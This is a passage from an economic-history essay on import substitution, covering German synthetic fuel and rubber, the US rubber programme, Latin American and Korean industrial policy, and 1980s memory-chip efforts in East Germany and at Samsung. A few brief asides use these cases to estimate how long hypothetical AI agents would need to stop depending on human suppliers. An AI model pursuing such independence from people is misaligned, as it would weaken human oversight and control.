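The Bombing Survey's monthly figures show that German synthetic fuel output fell by about 95%, and by September there was very little new fuel to transport. Krammer argues instead that the bombing defeated the fuel industry by wrecking transport rather than by crippling production, and cites post-war estimates that Germany lost only 13% of its productive capacity. But capacity measures what the equipment could make if everything around it worked, so it could stay high while output collapsed. Damaged railways certainly made the shortage worse.

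Rubber production fell with fuel production because the rubber plants depended on the fuel plants. The rubber plant at Hüls took about half a year to return to full production after a heavy raid in June 1943, then lost most of its gas in 1944 when bombers hit the two fuel plants that supplied it. The biggest Buna plant, at Schkopau, stopped because its hydrogen came from the fuel plant at Leuna. By the end of the year Germany was making 2,000 tons of rubber a month, a sixth of the wartime peak, though the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no sign that this had yet held back the army. The loss of nitrogen, which came largely from the same fuel plants, mattered sooner, as munitions makers began filling shells with explosive mixed with rock salt.

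### The American rubber programme

The United States had all the oil it needed but bought most of its rubber from Asia. In August 1940, more than a year before the country entered the war, people from the chemical, oil and rubber industries met a government advisory committee to discuss a synthetic rubber programme. According to *Technical Reports and Standards*, an archived history of the programme, they brought preliminary plans for plants that could make 100,000 tons a year.

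After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, traders shipped 114,000 tons of natural rubber from the Far East to America, all they could find, before Singapore fell in February 1942. The government asked citizens to hand in scrap rubber and unused tyres. These supplies gave the military some time while builders finished the synthetic rubber plants.

The main product was GR-S (government rubber-styrene), the American name for Buna-S, the butadiene-styrene rubber that IG Farben had developed. The Polymer Science Learning Center lists annual GR-S output.

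| Year | GR-S output, tons |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

American factories reached large-scale production about two years after Japan cut off the supply of natural rubber, or three years after the first plans. Their GR-S output in 1944 was more than four times the peak wartime annual capacity of Germany's Buna plants.

This was still less than people had expected. Time's *Post-Baruch Report*, published after a presidential committee's 1942 inquiry into the rubber shortage, described two large butadiene plants as almost complete and 22 more as due by the following July. It forecast more than a million tons of synthetic rubber in 1944. That estimate included other types besides GR-S, but GR-S made up most of the programme, and its output was only about two-thirds of the forecast total.

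The United States probably saved the most time by using known chemistry. American companies had invented several synthetic rubbers, such as neoprene and butyl, but for general use the government chose a type that German factories were already making. The companies could make butadiene from petroleum or grain alcohol, both of which large American industries handled, so they did not have to start with coal and acetylene. The Historical Marker Database's *United States Synthetic Rubber Program 1939-1945* also credits the government with bringing together companies that would normally compete, along with university and government laboratories, to develop one general-purpose rubber.

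The price of synthetic rubber mattered little to the United States once Japan held the plantations, because the country could no longer buy enough natural rubber at any price. Hitler had made much the same argument for expensive tyres six years earlier, except that Germany lacked foreign currency. In either country, a company that had to sell synthetic rubber at the peacetime price of natural rubber would have had much less reason to build so many plants so quickly.

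### Research time and construction time

How long these replacements took depends on the starting point. Germany reached its highest output of synthetic fuel less than eight years after the Four Year Plan began, but about 34 years after Bergius's first experiments. The American rubber programme looks even faster, but much of its research had taken place in Germany before it began.

Construction time is most useful for predicting how soon a country can replace an import when the country already knows how to make the substitute. Otherwise the forecast must also include research time, which is much harder to predict. More money can pay for several plants at once, but it can't guarantee that a chemist will find a working catalyst next year. The same is true of AI agents trying to replace something people supply. If engineers already know how to automate the work, the agents mostly need machines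 and time to install them, but when nobody knows how, the speed at which they can build factories is a poor guide to how long they will depend on people.

### After the war

At the Potsdam Conference in July 1945, the Allies banned synthetic fuel production in Germany. According to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163*, they did so because the Nazi government had created the industry for strategic purposes and post-war Germany had better economic uses for its coal. Even if the Allies had allowed production, the plants probably would not have survived long without the old tariffs and guarantees.

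Companies bought some of the American rubber plants. Woomer (2010) describes one in West Virginia, which shut in 1946 when the government ended the programme there. Union Carbide bought the butadiene and styrene units the next year and converted them to make other chemicals. The tyre company B. F. Goodrich bought the part that made the rubber and produced synthetic rubber there commercially until the 1960s.

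## Import substitution in Latin America, with South Korea as a contrast

Germany and the United States each replaced a few materials because of war. In the 1950s and 1960s, Latin American governments tried to replace most of their countries' manufactured imports with goods made at home. They did this in peacetime, mainly in the hope of faster growth.

### The case for the policy

Around 1950, the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer independently argued that countries exporting food and raw materials would get less and less for them. As people grow richer, they spend more of their extra income on manufactured goods than on coffee or wheat, so the price of coffee falls relative to the price of a machine. If a tractor costs 100 sacks of coffee in one decade and 130 in a later one, the country has to export 30% more coffee to buy the same tractor. Prebisch therefore doubted that exports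 could pay for both consumer goods and machines, so he wanted poor countries to save their foreign currency for machines.

Trade economists such as Jacob Viner disputed the claim that prices were bound to move this way. Irwin finds that the policy's best-known supporters also had doubts early on. Singer warned in 1953 that tariffs might leave poor countries with permanently expensive factories, though he often saw no alternative. Ragnar Nurkse, another development economist, pointed out that keeping out luxury imports would draw a country's scarce capital into making luxuries. By the early 1960s Prebisch himself complained of "exaggerated protectionism" and of duties above 500%.

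Prebisch later admitted that he had been supplying a theory for what the larger Latin American countries were already doing. Many of the import barriers began as emergency responses to a shortage of foreign currency, and Irwin thinks domestic political coalitions kept them in place. So it is hard to say how well a carefully planned import substitution policy would have worked.

### From cloth to cars

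Import substitution in Latin America began largely by accident. The First World War interrupted shipping, and the Depression left countries without the foreign currency to pay for imports, so local firms expanded to fill the gap. After 1945 it became deliberate policy. According to Baer's *Import Substitution and Industrialization in Latin America*, countries usually began with simple consumer goods and building materials, moved on to consumer goods that needed more capital and skill, and then to cars, steel, chemicals and engineering products. The Soviet Union had done nearly the reverse, giving priority to machine building. Unlike most of its neighbours, Brazil promoted finished goods, materials and machines at the same time.

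By the mid-1950s Prebisch thought that Latin America had finished the easy part, replacing imported consumer goods. The next industries needed big factories to keep costs down, and each country wanted its own factories. In the late 1960s, 90 firms in eight Latin American countries made a total of 600,000 cars and trucks a year, an average of about 6,700 each. Chile alone had about a dozen car firms. Baer cites a study of car making in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico that found factory costs 60 to 150% higher than in the United States. Besides having short production runs, the factories had trouble with uneven castings and forgings, and the skilled machinists needed to correct them were scarce. Prebisch wanted the countries to form a common market so that each could specialise, but little came of this in time.

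Firms inside the new industries also resisted. Those that had started by making consumer goods from imported parts pressed governments not to promote domestic parts and machines, because these would have cost them more. The size of a tariff does not measure how much these firms stood to lose.

### Effective protection

A tariff on a finished good protects only the work that a domestic factory adds to its inputs. Economists therefore calculate an effective rate of protection, the percentage by which tariffs allow that added value to exceed what it would be under free trade. For a good j the rate is

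(t_j − Σ a_ij t_i) / (1 − Σ a_ij)

where t_j is the tariff on the good, t_i is the tariff on input i, and a_ij is the share of input i in the good's value at world prices. The symbol Σ means adding up over all the inputs.

If a radio sells for $100 on the world market and contains $60 worth of parts, a factory under free trade has $40 left for wages, profits and wear on its machines. With a 50% tariff on radios and none on parts, the factory can charge $150, still pays $60 for parts, and has $90 left. That is 125% more than $40, which matches the formula's result, 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25.

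| Case | Price of radio | Cost of parts | Value added | Effective protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | $100 | $60 | $40 | 0% |
| 50% tariff on radios only | $150 | $60 | $90 | 125% |
| 50% tariff on radios and parts | $150 | $90 | $60 | 50% |
| Radio exported, 50% tariff on parts | $100 | $90 | $10 | −75% |

If the government also protects the makers of parts, the radio factory loses a third of its value added, which explains the lobbying. The exporter in the last row does far worse because it sells at the world price but pays the protected price for parts. In the second row, making the radio at home saves the country only $40 of foreign currency, because it still imports the parts, yet the factory can spend up to $90 doing so and stay in business.

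Economists who measured these rates in the 1960s and 1970s found them high and erratic. Irwin describes a 1971 comparison of developing countries in which Bela Balassa could see no deliberate strategy behind the differences between industries. Several Latin American countries had much higher effective tariffs on consumer goods than on materials or machines. Levy-Orlik, in *Protectionism and industrialization*, cites estimated rates for Mexico in 1970 that were negative for farming and mining and high for modern consumer goods. Farming and mining were the older export sectors, so Mexico was penalising some of the industries that could earn the foreign currency its new factories needed.

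### Needing machines instead of goods

The effect on imports differed greatly by type of good. Baer gives the share of each type that was imported in the region's two largest economies.

| Country and year | Consumer goods | Materials and parts | Machines and other capital goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 1949 | 9.0% | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| Brazil, 1964 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Mexico, 1950 | 2.4% | 13.2% | 66.5% |
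| Mexico, 1960 | 1.3% | 10.4% | 54.9% |

Mexico had almost stopped importing consumer goods but still bought more than half of its capital goods abroad, and by 1965 that share had risen again to 60%. Government policy helped keep it high. Levy-Orlik explains that Latin American governments wanted as much investment as possible at low cost, so they subsidised imported machinery with cheap loans and kept their currencies overvalued, which made imports cheaper still. Domestic machine makers therefore had to compete with subsidised imports.

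The imported share of Brazil's capital goods fell from nearly two-thirds to a tenth in fifteen years. Brazil had a bigger market than its neighbours and had promoted machine building from early on. This suggests that a large country can make most of its own machines if it tries, but the table does not show how advanced those machines were. Levy-Orlik reports that the capital goods Latin America made were technically simpler than those it imported, and that subsidiaries of foreign companies made many of them. The parent companies decided what to make locally and had no obligation to teach anyone how to design the next model, so the knowledge needed to improve a Brazilian-made machine could stay abroad.

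Baer thought import substitution had left Latin America in a "new and more dangerous dependency". Previously, a country whose coffee earnings fell could stop importing consumer goods, and the shortage would encourage local workshops to make them. Once most imports were parts, materials and machines, cutting them meant stopping factories. Argentina and Colombia had industrial recessions of this kind. The foreign currency to pay for these imports still came mainly from the exports that Prebisch had distrusted. In the late 1960s, food and raw materials made up over 90% of Argentina's and Brazil's exports and about three-quarters of Mexico's.

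AI agents that had automated everything except chipmaking might be more exposed than the Latin American economies were. They would have few inessential imports to give up and no export like coffee, unless people still wanted their work.

### Brazil's reserved computer market

In 1977 Brazil's military government began reserving the small-computer market for Brazilian firms. Earlier import substitution had welcomed foreign companies that built factories in the country, but the government now wanted technological autonomy and shut them out almost completely. IBM and Burroughs could still make large mainframes in Brazil, but no foreign firm could make microcomputers there.

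Brazilian engineers took American computers apart and copied nearly every design on the market, including Apple's. By the mid-1980s they were mostly copying the IBM PC. Ten firms supplied about 80% of legal sales. The IBM copies used Intel's chip designs, and imported chips were expensive. The government also required computer makers to buy Brazilian components, such as transistors, capacitors and picture tubes, from a few suppliers that charged two to five times international prices.

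Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, tested how far the firms had caught up. They collected 2,461 prices for 513 Brazilian models from lists published in a São Paulo newspaper between October 1984 and July 1992. Computers in Brazil and the United States had different features, so comparing average prices would have been misleading. They estimated how much each feature, such as memory, disk capacity or processor type, added to a computer's price, then worked out what the same machine would have cost in the United States.

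A Brazilian machine generally cost 70 to 100% more than its equivalent abroad. The gap varied from year to year and was only 27% in 1988, though exchange-rate controls distorted the comparison around then. In 1985, a given sum bought in Brazil what it had bought in the United States in mid-1981. By 1990, Brazil lagged by more than five years.

The Brazilian firms did learn. From 1984 to 1990, the price of a computer with given features fell by about 17% a year. But computers abroad improved faster, so Brazil fell further behind. The same rate of learning might have closed the gap in an industry where the leading technology improved more slowly.

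Large companies and public bodies had to buy legal computers because inspectors could raid them, while many individuals bought smuggled ones. By one estimate, smugglers had 65% of the market by 1991. The law thus fell hardest on the organisations most likely to use computers productively, and exporters such as the car industry complained that it held back their automation. Luzio and Greenstein (1995) estimate that protection cost buyers close to 20% of what they spent on Brazilian microcomputers. Their earlier working paper put the loss at 33%, so the estimate is sensitive to method, though both figures are large.

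Fernando Collor became president in 1990 after promising to remove the protection by the end of 1992. Customers delayed their orders to wait for imports. The firms closed inefficient product lines and cut prices by about 15% a quarter, which suggests that part of the earlier gap came from a lack of competition, not only a lack of skill. The lag was still four years. Many engineers lost their jobs, and most of those who stayed ended up as sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies. After about fifteen years of protection, Brazil had learned to copy computers but could not make them competitively.

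### Growth before 1980, debt after it

Computers were an unusually bad case, and the wider record is more favourable. *Industrial Policy and Growth* (Shapiro, 2005) compares Latin America before and after governments removed most of the protection. The region's economy grew by about 5% a year from 1950 to 1980, and by about 4% when it recovered from the crises of the 1980s. Neither Brazil nor Mexico regained its earlier pace, though Chile and Argentina grew faster in the 1990s than they had under import substitution. Latin American manufacturing output grew by only 1.4% a year from 1980 to 2000, compared with 9.1% in East Asia.

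Nearly all of Latin America's later successes in manufactured exports came from industries that governments had established under import substitution, the exception being plants that assembled imported parts for export. Brazil kept more of its engineering industry than its neighbours did, and researchers whom Shapiro cites think this was probably partly because it had a large market and removed protection late. In the early 1970s, Baer pointed out that critics had counted the waste from import substitution, but hardly anyone had measured how much better workers and managers became at their jobs.

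The before-and-after comparison does not prove that protection caused the growth. The economist W. Arthur Lewis later noted that world trade grew about 9% a year in that period, so other policies might have done as well or better. The slump after 1980 does not prove that protection had failed, either. The debt crisis of 1982 hit the whole region, and in the 1990s several governments opened their markets while their currencies were overvalued, making it very hard for domestic factories to compete with imports. Shapiro also cites work by Dani Rodrik and others showing that the inefficiency of import substitution, measured at a single point in time, was too small to explain slow growth.

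However, debt is only partly a rival explanation. The new industries needed a lot of foreign currency, and countries borrowed abroad when they could not earn enough of it. Latin America's manufactured exports grew in the 1970s but did not keep up with its imports. If the region had exported more of what it made, it would have needed to borrow less, and rising interest rates would have hurt it less.

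### South Korea's heavy industry drive, 1973 to 1979

South Korea also protected its industries, and its drive into heavy industry began with a fear of losing a supplier. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry, while North Korea had spent the decade building one. South Korea's first attempts to make weapons failed because the materials weren't good enough. President Park Chung-hee's government therefore decided to start with the industries that supply arms makers, and in January 1973 it announced a drive in steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

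Foreign lenders had already turned down several such projects. In 1969 the World Bank blocked a steel mill, concluding that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The government pressed ahead with tax breaks for investment and subsidised loans at interest rates averaging five percentage points below ordinary ones. An assassin killed Park, the drive's sponsor, in 1979, and his successors soon removed most of the subsidies.

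Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, estimates the drive's effect from its sudden start and end. He compares the gap between targeted industries and other Korean manufacturing industries in each year until 1986 with the gap in 1972, the last year before the drive. If the two groups would otherwise have kept growing alike, as they had from 1967 to 1972, the change in the gap is the effect of the policy. These are his preferred estimates for the years after 1972.

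| Outcome in targeted industries | Change relative to other industries |
|---|---|
| Output | +128% |
| Investment | +81% |
| Employment | +64% |
| Output per worker | +17% |
| Prices | −10% |
| Chance of an export advantage | +11 percentage points |

An export advantage here means that a product makes up a larger share of Korea's exports than of world exports. Export gains appeared slowly and were largest after the drive ended, so a 1979 evaluation would have missed much of them. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and other targeted products also grew faster, while those that supplied the targeted industries gained little.

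Most of the extra output came from more workers, machines and materials, since output per worker rose far less than output. The estimated size of the effect also depends on which data are used. Lane's more detailed figures begin only in 1970. A coarser set goes back to 1967, which makes it a better test of whether the two groups had been growing alike. By the same calculation, it implies an increase in output of about 77%, which is still large but has a wide margin of error.

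### Exports and imported machines

Korea kept importing machinery and materials. Before 1973 it had let exporters in any industry buy foreign inputs almost as if trade were free. During the drive it redirected these exemptions to heavy industry. Favoured firms avoided about 80% of the import duty on average, and some paid none. Lane finds no sign that tariffs on heavy industry's finished products rose much. In the radio example, this would make the parts cheaper without letting the factory charge much more for the radio.

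The planners paid for these imports by requiring firms to export. They wanted heavy industry to supply half of the country's exports by 1980, and by 1983 it supplied more than half of manufactured exports. Export targets also gave officials a test that firms could not pass just by charging captive customers more. Levy-Orlik writes that almost any firm in Mexico could apply for protection, and the government asked for nothing in return. Shapiro thinks the contrast was less absolute. By 1970 Brazil had a programme that let firms import duty-free in exchange for exports, but Latin American governments generally set fewer such conditions and enforced them less well.

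So Korea, like Mexico, still needed foreign machines. It was less vulnerable because its new industries earned foreign currency themselves instead of relying on farms and mines for it. Those earnings didn't protect it from a supplier that refused to sell.

### Objections to the Korean case

Korea's planners may have picked industries that were about to take off anyway. They had studied Japan, which had developed many of the same industries a decade or so earlier, and some of their plan came directly from a Japanese one. Lane answers that foreign lenders expected these industries to fail. He also compares the same industries across countries and finds that Korea was 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to gain an export advantage in them than countries at a similar level of development. A worldwide boom in heavy industry is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the comparison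 cannot rule out something particular to Korea.

A larger gap in the evidence is the drive's cost. Lane compares targeted industries with others, and he states that he has not counted the cost or whether the economy as a whole gained. Cheap loans to shipyards used money that could have gone elsewhere. Lane finds that investment in other industries did not fall, but it might have risen more without the drive. Earlier research was less favorable. A 1996 study found that the more Korea protected an industry, the worse its productivity did, and a 1990 study argued that the drive may have hurt exports compared with those of similar economies. Lane's data and methods are better suited to isolating the drive's effect on the industries it targeted, but they do not show whether it was worth the money.

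Even if it was, other governments might not be able to repeat it. Park ruled as an autocrat, faced a hostile neighbour and could cut off credit to a firm that missed its targets. Lane thinks success probably depends on capable officials and on political incentives to enforce such conditions. Korea could also export to rich countries that were willing to buy. Baer doubted that Latin America could have relied on such exports in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States and Europe were reluctant to let in manufactured goods such as textiles from poorer countries.

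## Memory chips in the 1980s: East Germany and South Korea

In the 1980s East Germany and the South Korean company Samsung, both well behind the United States and Japan, tried to catch up in making DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers. A new generation of DRAM arrived roughly every three years and held four times as much data as the last, going from 64 kilobits to 256 kilobits, one megabit and then four megabits. By 1992 Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker. East Germany made its megabit chip only in small numbers before the country ceased to exist in 1990.

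### The Soviet bloc chooses to copy

The Soviet Union entered the chip industry early. Engineers at two American companies made the first integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, around 1958. In August 1962 the Soviet leadership ordered a microelectronics centre to be built in a new settlement near Moscow, soon renamed Zelenograd. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, by Malashevich and Malashevich, describes a plan for five research institutes and three experimental plants, which would develop chips and the materials and machines for making them, then hand the results to factories around the country. By early 1971 the centre employed 12,800 people. Malashevich and Malashevich rate its first products as equal to the world level, though one of the two writers worked for a Zelenograd chip company.

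According to an often-told story, Alexander Shokin, who ran the Soviet electronics industry, gave his engineers a Texas Instruments circuit, the SN-51, and three months to copy it exactly. Malashevich and Malashevich write that exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials, processes and equipment differed. Engineers sometimes built a chip that did the same job in another way, and sometimes designed their own.

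The bloc took a similar approach to computers. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies began a joint series, the Ryad, modelled on IBM's System/360. Donig (2009), in *Vorbild und Klassenfeind*, finds that the Soviet Union encouraged East Germany's enthusiasm for American technology. The Ryad machines were functional duplicates of IBM's, so they could run IBM's software with small changes. Copying lowered the risk of choosing a bad design, but according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* (1979), designing and launching the machines took as long as IBM had needed for the originals.

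The same study lists when the Soviet Union first produced machines comparable to American ones.

| American computer | Soviet counterpart | Soviet production began | Lag, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 650 | Ural 1 | 1955 | 1 |
| IBM 702 | Ural 4 | 1962 | 7 |
| IBM 1620 | Nairi 1 | 1964 | 4 |
| IBM 7094 | BESM-6 | 1966 | 4 |
| IBM 360 series | Ryad | 1972–73 | 6–8 |

The lag varied but did not shrink. First production dates may also understate the gap, since they don't show how many machines followed or how well they worked. Wellman's *A Chip in the Curtain* (1989) cites estimates from 1985 that put the Soviet Union 10 to 15 years behind in computer technology. It also reports that a Soviet institute director admitted Soviet microprocessors cost ten times as much as those made elsewhere.

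### Why a chip is so hard to copy

An engineer can work out a chip's circuit by photographing it layer by layer, but the chip's physical form "gives no clue to the closely controlled manufacturing technology required to produce it", as the economist Joseph Berliner wrote in 1976. *Constructing Socialism* (Stokes 2000) quotes Berliner to explain why reverse engineering, which had worked well for the Soviet bloc with older machines, stopped working.

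A factory makes chips in batches on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It prints a pattern on the wafer with light, a step called lithography, then etches material away, adds new layers and fires atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. It repeats these steps many times. A speck of dust or a trace of the wrong chemical at any point can ruin a chip. The share of chips that work is called the yield, and copying a design does not raise it.

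A simple formula shows how yield depends on cleanliness. If fatal defects fall at random on the wafer, then

yield = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of a chip, D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area, and e is about 2.718. Suppose that two factories each spend $1,000 on processing a wafer with 100 square centimetres of usable silicon. The clean factory has one fatal defect per square centimetre and the dirty one has six. In this invented example, both start with a chip of half a square centimetre, then move to a new generation twice as large.

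| Factory and chip | Yield | Working chips per wafer | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, old chip | 61% | 121 | $8 |
| Dirty, old chip | 5% | 10 | $100 |
| Clean, new chip | 37% | 37 | $27 |
| Dirty, new chip | 0.25% | 1 in every 4 wafers | $4,000 |

The dirty factory is no dirtier than before, but its chips now cost about 150 times as much as its rival's, up from 12 times. Real defects cluster, so yields are better than the formula predicts, and chips did not usually double in area with each generation. But their circuits also became finer, so smaller specks could ruin them. A factory that doesn't improve therefore falls behind, and one that improves slowly may too.

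Chips also took more work to design. Stokes notes that Intel's first microprocessor, announced in 1971, took nine person-months to develop, while its first 32-bit processor, in 1981, took 100 person-years.

Engineers raise yield mostly by running wafers, finding out why chips failed and adjusting the process. AI agents might diagnose faults much faster than people, but they would still have to wait weeks for each wafer to pass through the factory.

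### East Germany's programme

In 1977 the Central Committee of East Germany's ruling party learned that the country was up to nine years behind the leaders in microelectronics (Marotz 2014, *On the way to world class*). The lag threatened its machinery exports, because Western customers increasingly wanted machines with electronic controls. At the start of 1978 the government founded a state combine, Mikroelektronik, in Erfurt.

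Stokes puts research spending on microelectronics at about 20 billion East German marks from 1981 to 1988. This is close to the whole research budget he gives for the electrical and electronics industry, which was about 2.3 billion marks a year in the early 1980s and 3.7 billion in 1987, so it probably covers much more than chips. For the most advanced chips, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, approved 2.2 billion marks for research and 6.4 billion for plant from 1987 to 1990.

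At first East Germany had help from Japan. In March 1981 the head of Mikroelektronik visited the president of Toshiba with a long list of requests. He wanted Toshiba to let East German specialists study its production, answer their questions about poor yields of 16-kilobit chips, and sell them an American lithography machine. He politely threatened to break off business. Toshiba's president agreed to most of the list but asked for four weeks to consider the equipment. By early 1982, under American pressure, Toshiba was warning that it could not keep cooperating as before.

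### The embargo and how East Germany got round it

The pressure on Toshiba was part of a system of export controls, which are legal limits a supplier state sets on selling particular goods or technology abroad. The United States, Japan and most NATO members coordinated theirs through a committee known as CoCom, which kept lists of goods that members should not sell to communist countries. Exporters of many other goods needed a licence. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the United States took longer than any other country to approve sales, regularly applied stricter rules than CoCom's, and was the only one to block sales for political reasons. In 1979, after critics complained that the existing rules focused too much on products and too little on know-how, Congress called for controls on whole classes of "critical" technologies. Presidents Carter and Reagan then tightened the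 restrictions.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, bought embargoed machines through front companies. According to an internal report from the mid-1980s, it paid 3 to 8% above the list price for goods from the American computer maker DEC that needed an export licence, 30% above for embargoed goods and as much as 100% above for goods under the strictest embargo.

Delivery was often a bigger problem than price. In early 1988 a trading company in Vienna sent the Stasi a DEC computer by truck, but Bulgarian officials seized it and questioned the driver for four days. That July a Bulgarian company offered East Germany the same model, probably the same machine, for $2.15 million, and East Germany paid. In January 1989 the Stasi reported that the lack of an ion implanter, the machine that fires atoms into silicon, was endangering series production of the megabit chip. Agents had bought one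 in the United States and got it as far as Argentina, but the plane that was to carry it onward did not get permission to take off.

East Germany also tried to get chipmaking machines from its allies. Mittag and Honecker (1988), in *Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988*, describe an agreement covering the 84 types of equipment needed for the megabit chip. East Germany would develop and make 29 of them, the Soviet Union 33 and other allies 7, which left 15 with no maker in the bloc. In 1987 the Soviet Union also delivered only 60%, by value, of the finished components it had promised.

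### The chip of September 1988

On 12 September 1988, engineers from the Carl Zeiss combine presented a one-megabit chip to the East German leader, Erich Honecker. He took a prototype to Moscow to show Mikhail Gorbachev. Stokes thinks East Germany may have bought this prototype in the West or, if not, that it was a labour-intensive copy of Western technology. By then Toshiba had been mass-producing megabit chips for two years.

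East German engineers were better at making prototypes than at moving them into production. They had a prototype 256-kilobit chip in October 1987, a year ahead of plan. But according to an official report from early 1988, the previous-generation 64-kilobit chip had still not reached stable production with acceptable yields. The megabit project lacked about half the equipment for pilot production and 30% of the staff it needed. Only 20 of a planned 100 researchers were working on the four-megabit chip.

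Gerhard Schürer, the head of the planning commission, wanted to pause the building of new chip factories and invest in the makers of processing machinery, who exported at a profit. Günter Mittag, the party secretary for the economy, rejected this in May 1988. He pointed out that the country had spent 481 million valuta marks (a foreign-trade accounting unit equal to the West German mark) on Western components in six years. Because the Soviet Union was delivering so little, East Germany could not easily buy more abroad instead. But Mittag did not show that domestic chips would cost less than the imports.

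### What an East German chip cost

An East German 256-kilobit chip is often said to have cost 534 marks when a Western one sold for 5 to 7. The origin of this figure is uncertain, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement. Marotz gives a similar ratio for the megabit chip, which would have cost 100 times as much as Toshiba's. Part of that difference reflects scale, because the East German chip was made in small quantities at a research centre while Toshiba's was mass-produced.

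The price comparison also depends heavily on the exchange rate if the Western price of 5 to 7 was in West German marks. Officially, an East German mark was worth one West German mark, but Stokes puts its real value at a quarter of that, and perhaps much less.

| East German marks per West German mark | 534 marks converted | Multiple of the Western price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (official rate) | 534 | 76–107 |
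| 4 | 134 | 19–27 |
| 10 (for illustration) | 53 | 8–11 |

No single exchange rate is right, because planners set East German wages and material prices, while embargoed machines had to be bought with foreign currency. Still, the chip is far too expensive at any of these rates. Schürer, Beil and colleagues (1989) wrote *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlussfolgerungen* after a new party leader asked them for an unvarnished account of the economy. They wrote more cautiously that the country's microelectronic products cost several times the international level, and put the support these products needed at over 3 billion marks a year.

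The same chips looked profitable inside the bloc. According to Mittag and Honecker, integrated circuits worth 100 marks at East German prices brought in 202 marks when Mikroelektronik sold them to other socialist countries in 1987. Schürer attributed this to prices in the bloc being far above those on the world market. The allies had few other places to buy chips, for much the same reasons as East Germany, so their orders gave little sign of how far behind the factory was.

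### Samsung's entry, 1983 to 1992

Samsung had made simple chips since buying into a small Korean semiconductor company in 1974. In February 1983 the group's founder, Lee Byung-chul, announced that it would make advanced memory chips. Several large chipmakers would not sell it their technology, but Micron, then a small American company, licensed its design for a 64-kilobit chip, and Sharp of Japan licensed a manufacturing process. Samsung bought its machines from the American and Japanese companies that equipped its rivals. It built its first memory plant, at Giheung, in about six months.

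It also opened a subsidiary in California and hired Korean engineers who had studied in the United States and worked for American chip companies. They brought tacit knowledge that a licence could not provide. The engineers in California worked with teams in Korea on the next generations of memory chips.

Samsung had a working 64-kilobit chip by the end of 1983 and began exporting in 1984, just before the market collapsed. In 1985 the price fell from several dollars a chip to well under one dollar, less than it cost Samsung to make one. Intel stopped making DRAMs that year. Samsung's other businesses covered the losses, and the group kept investing, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on memory within a few years. Texas Instruments sued it over patents in 1986, and Samsung eventually paid royalties. Prices recovered in the late 1980s, partly because of a trade agreement between the United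 States and Japan, and by 1988 Samsung's memory business was making good profits.

| Generation | East Germany | Samsung's first working chip |
|---|---|---|
| 64 kilobits | No stable production by the end of 1987 | 1983 |
| 256 kilobits | Prototype in 1987 | 1984 |
| 1 megabit | Prototype in 1988 | 1986 |
| 4 megabits | Early research in 1988 | 1988 |
| 64 megabits | None | 1992, among the first in the world |

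So Samsung took about nine years to go from a licensed design to the frontier, but it did not become self-sufficient. In 1992 it still relied on foreign companies for most of its chipmaking machines, and foreign customers bought most of what it made. East Germany's task was much harder because it was trying to make the chips and a third of the types of chipmaking machine at the same time. AI agents that wanted to do without human suppliers altogether would face the same task as East Germany, though they might start with Samsung's access to machines and expertise.

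### Which explanation fits?

East Germany had money, engineers and political backing, so these were clearly not enough. Like Samsung, the East German state was willing to bear losses. But Samsung bore them to make a standard chip in large volumes, and every wafer gave its engineers another chance to raise the yield. East Germany made a wide range of chips in smaller numbers. Schürer and colleagues blamed this on too little division of labour with other countries, and thought the policy of having each combine make everything itself had been wasteful.

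The embargo delayed the megabit chip, which needed the missing implanter, and kept East German engineers from getting the testers they needed to develop a 32-bit processor. Even if the Stasi had paid double for every machine, the higher prices could at most have doubled the cost of a chip. Refused deliveries and the lack of help from the machines' makers probably mattered more than prices, because they kept yields low.

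Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, argues that in lagging industries the Soviet Union's internal obstacles to using foreign technology "dwarf those of the most stringent embargo" that the West could devise. In his view, success depends on whether the buyer can absorb a technology, spread it beyond a few showcase factories and build on it. He was writing before the controls of the 1980s had taken full effect, and about the Soviet Union, but East German experience gives his argument some support. A report from the late 1970s, when Toshiba was still helping East Germany, already put the cost of the country's microelectronic devices at five to ten times the international level. But CoCom existed then too, so this doesn't show what East Germany could have done with free access to Western machines.

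Central planning is the usual explanation for the internal obstacles. Stokes describes weak links between chipmakers and their customers, and plans that rewarded quantity over quality or novelty. He adds that the Stasi's deliveries made industry lazy about developing its own technology. In late 1985 a ministry ordered the Robotron combine to copy a DEC computer, although Robotron's engineers objected that the original would be ten years old by the time they produced the copy.

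The historian Olaf Klenke doubts that planning was the root cause, because planned economies had grown quickly for decades. In his view they declined when Western companies began to organise research, production and sales across borders, which the bloc could not do. The review essay *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR* presents this argument and a reply suggested by Stokes's work, which is that planning may have suited steel and cement, where orders could pass down a chain, better than electronics, where many organisations had to adjust to one another. In that case the same system could do well in the 1950s and badly in the 1980s.

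Comparing East Germany with Samsung cannot settle this dispute, because East Germany had central planning, an embargo, a sheltered market and little competition, while Samsung had none of these. Brazil's protected computer industry helps a little. It also fell further behind, even though it had private firms and access to Intel's chips, so an industry can fall behind in a fast-moving field without central planning or an embargo. But Brazil's case does not show how much central planning and the embargo hurt East Germany, whose share of the world microelectronics market halved during the 1980s to 0.4%.

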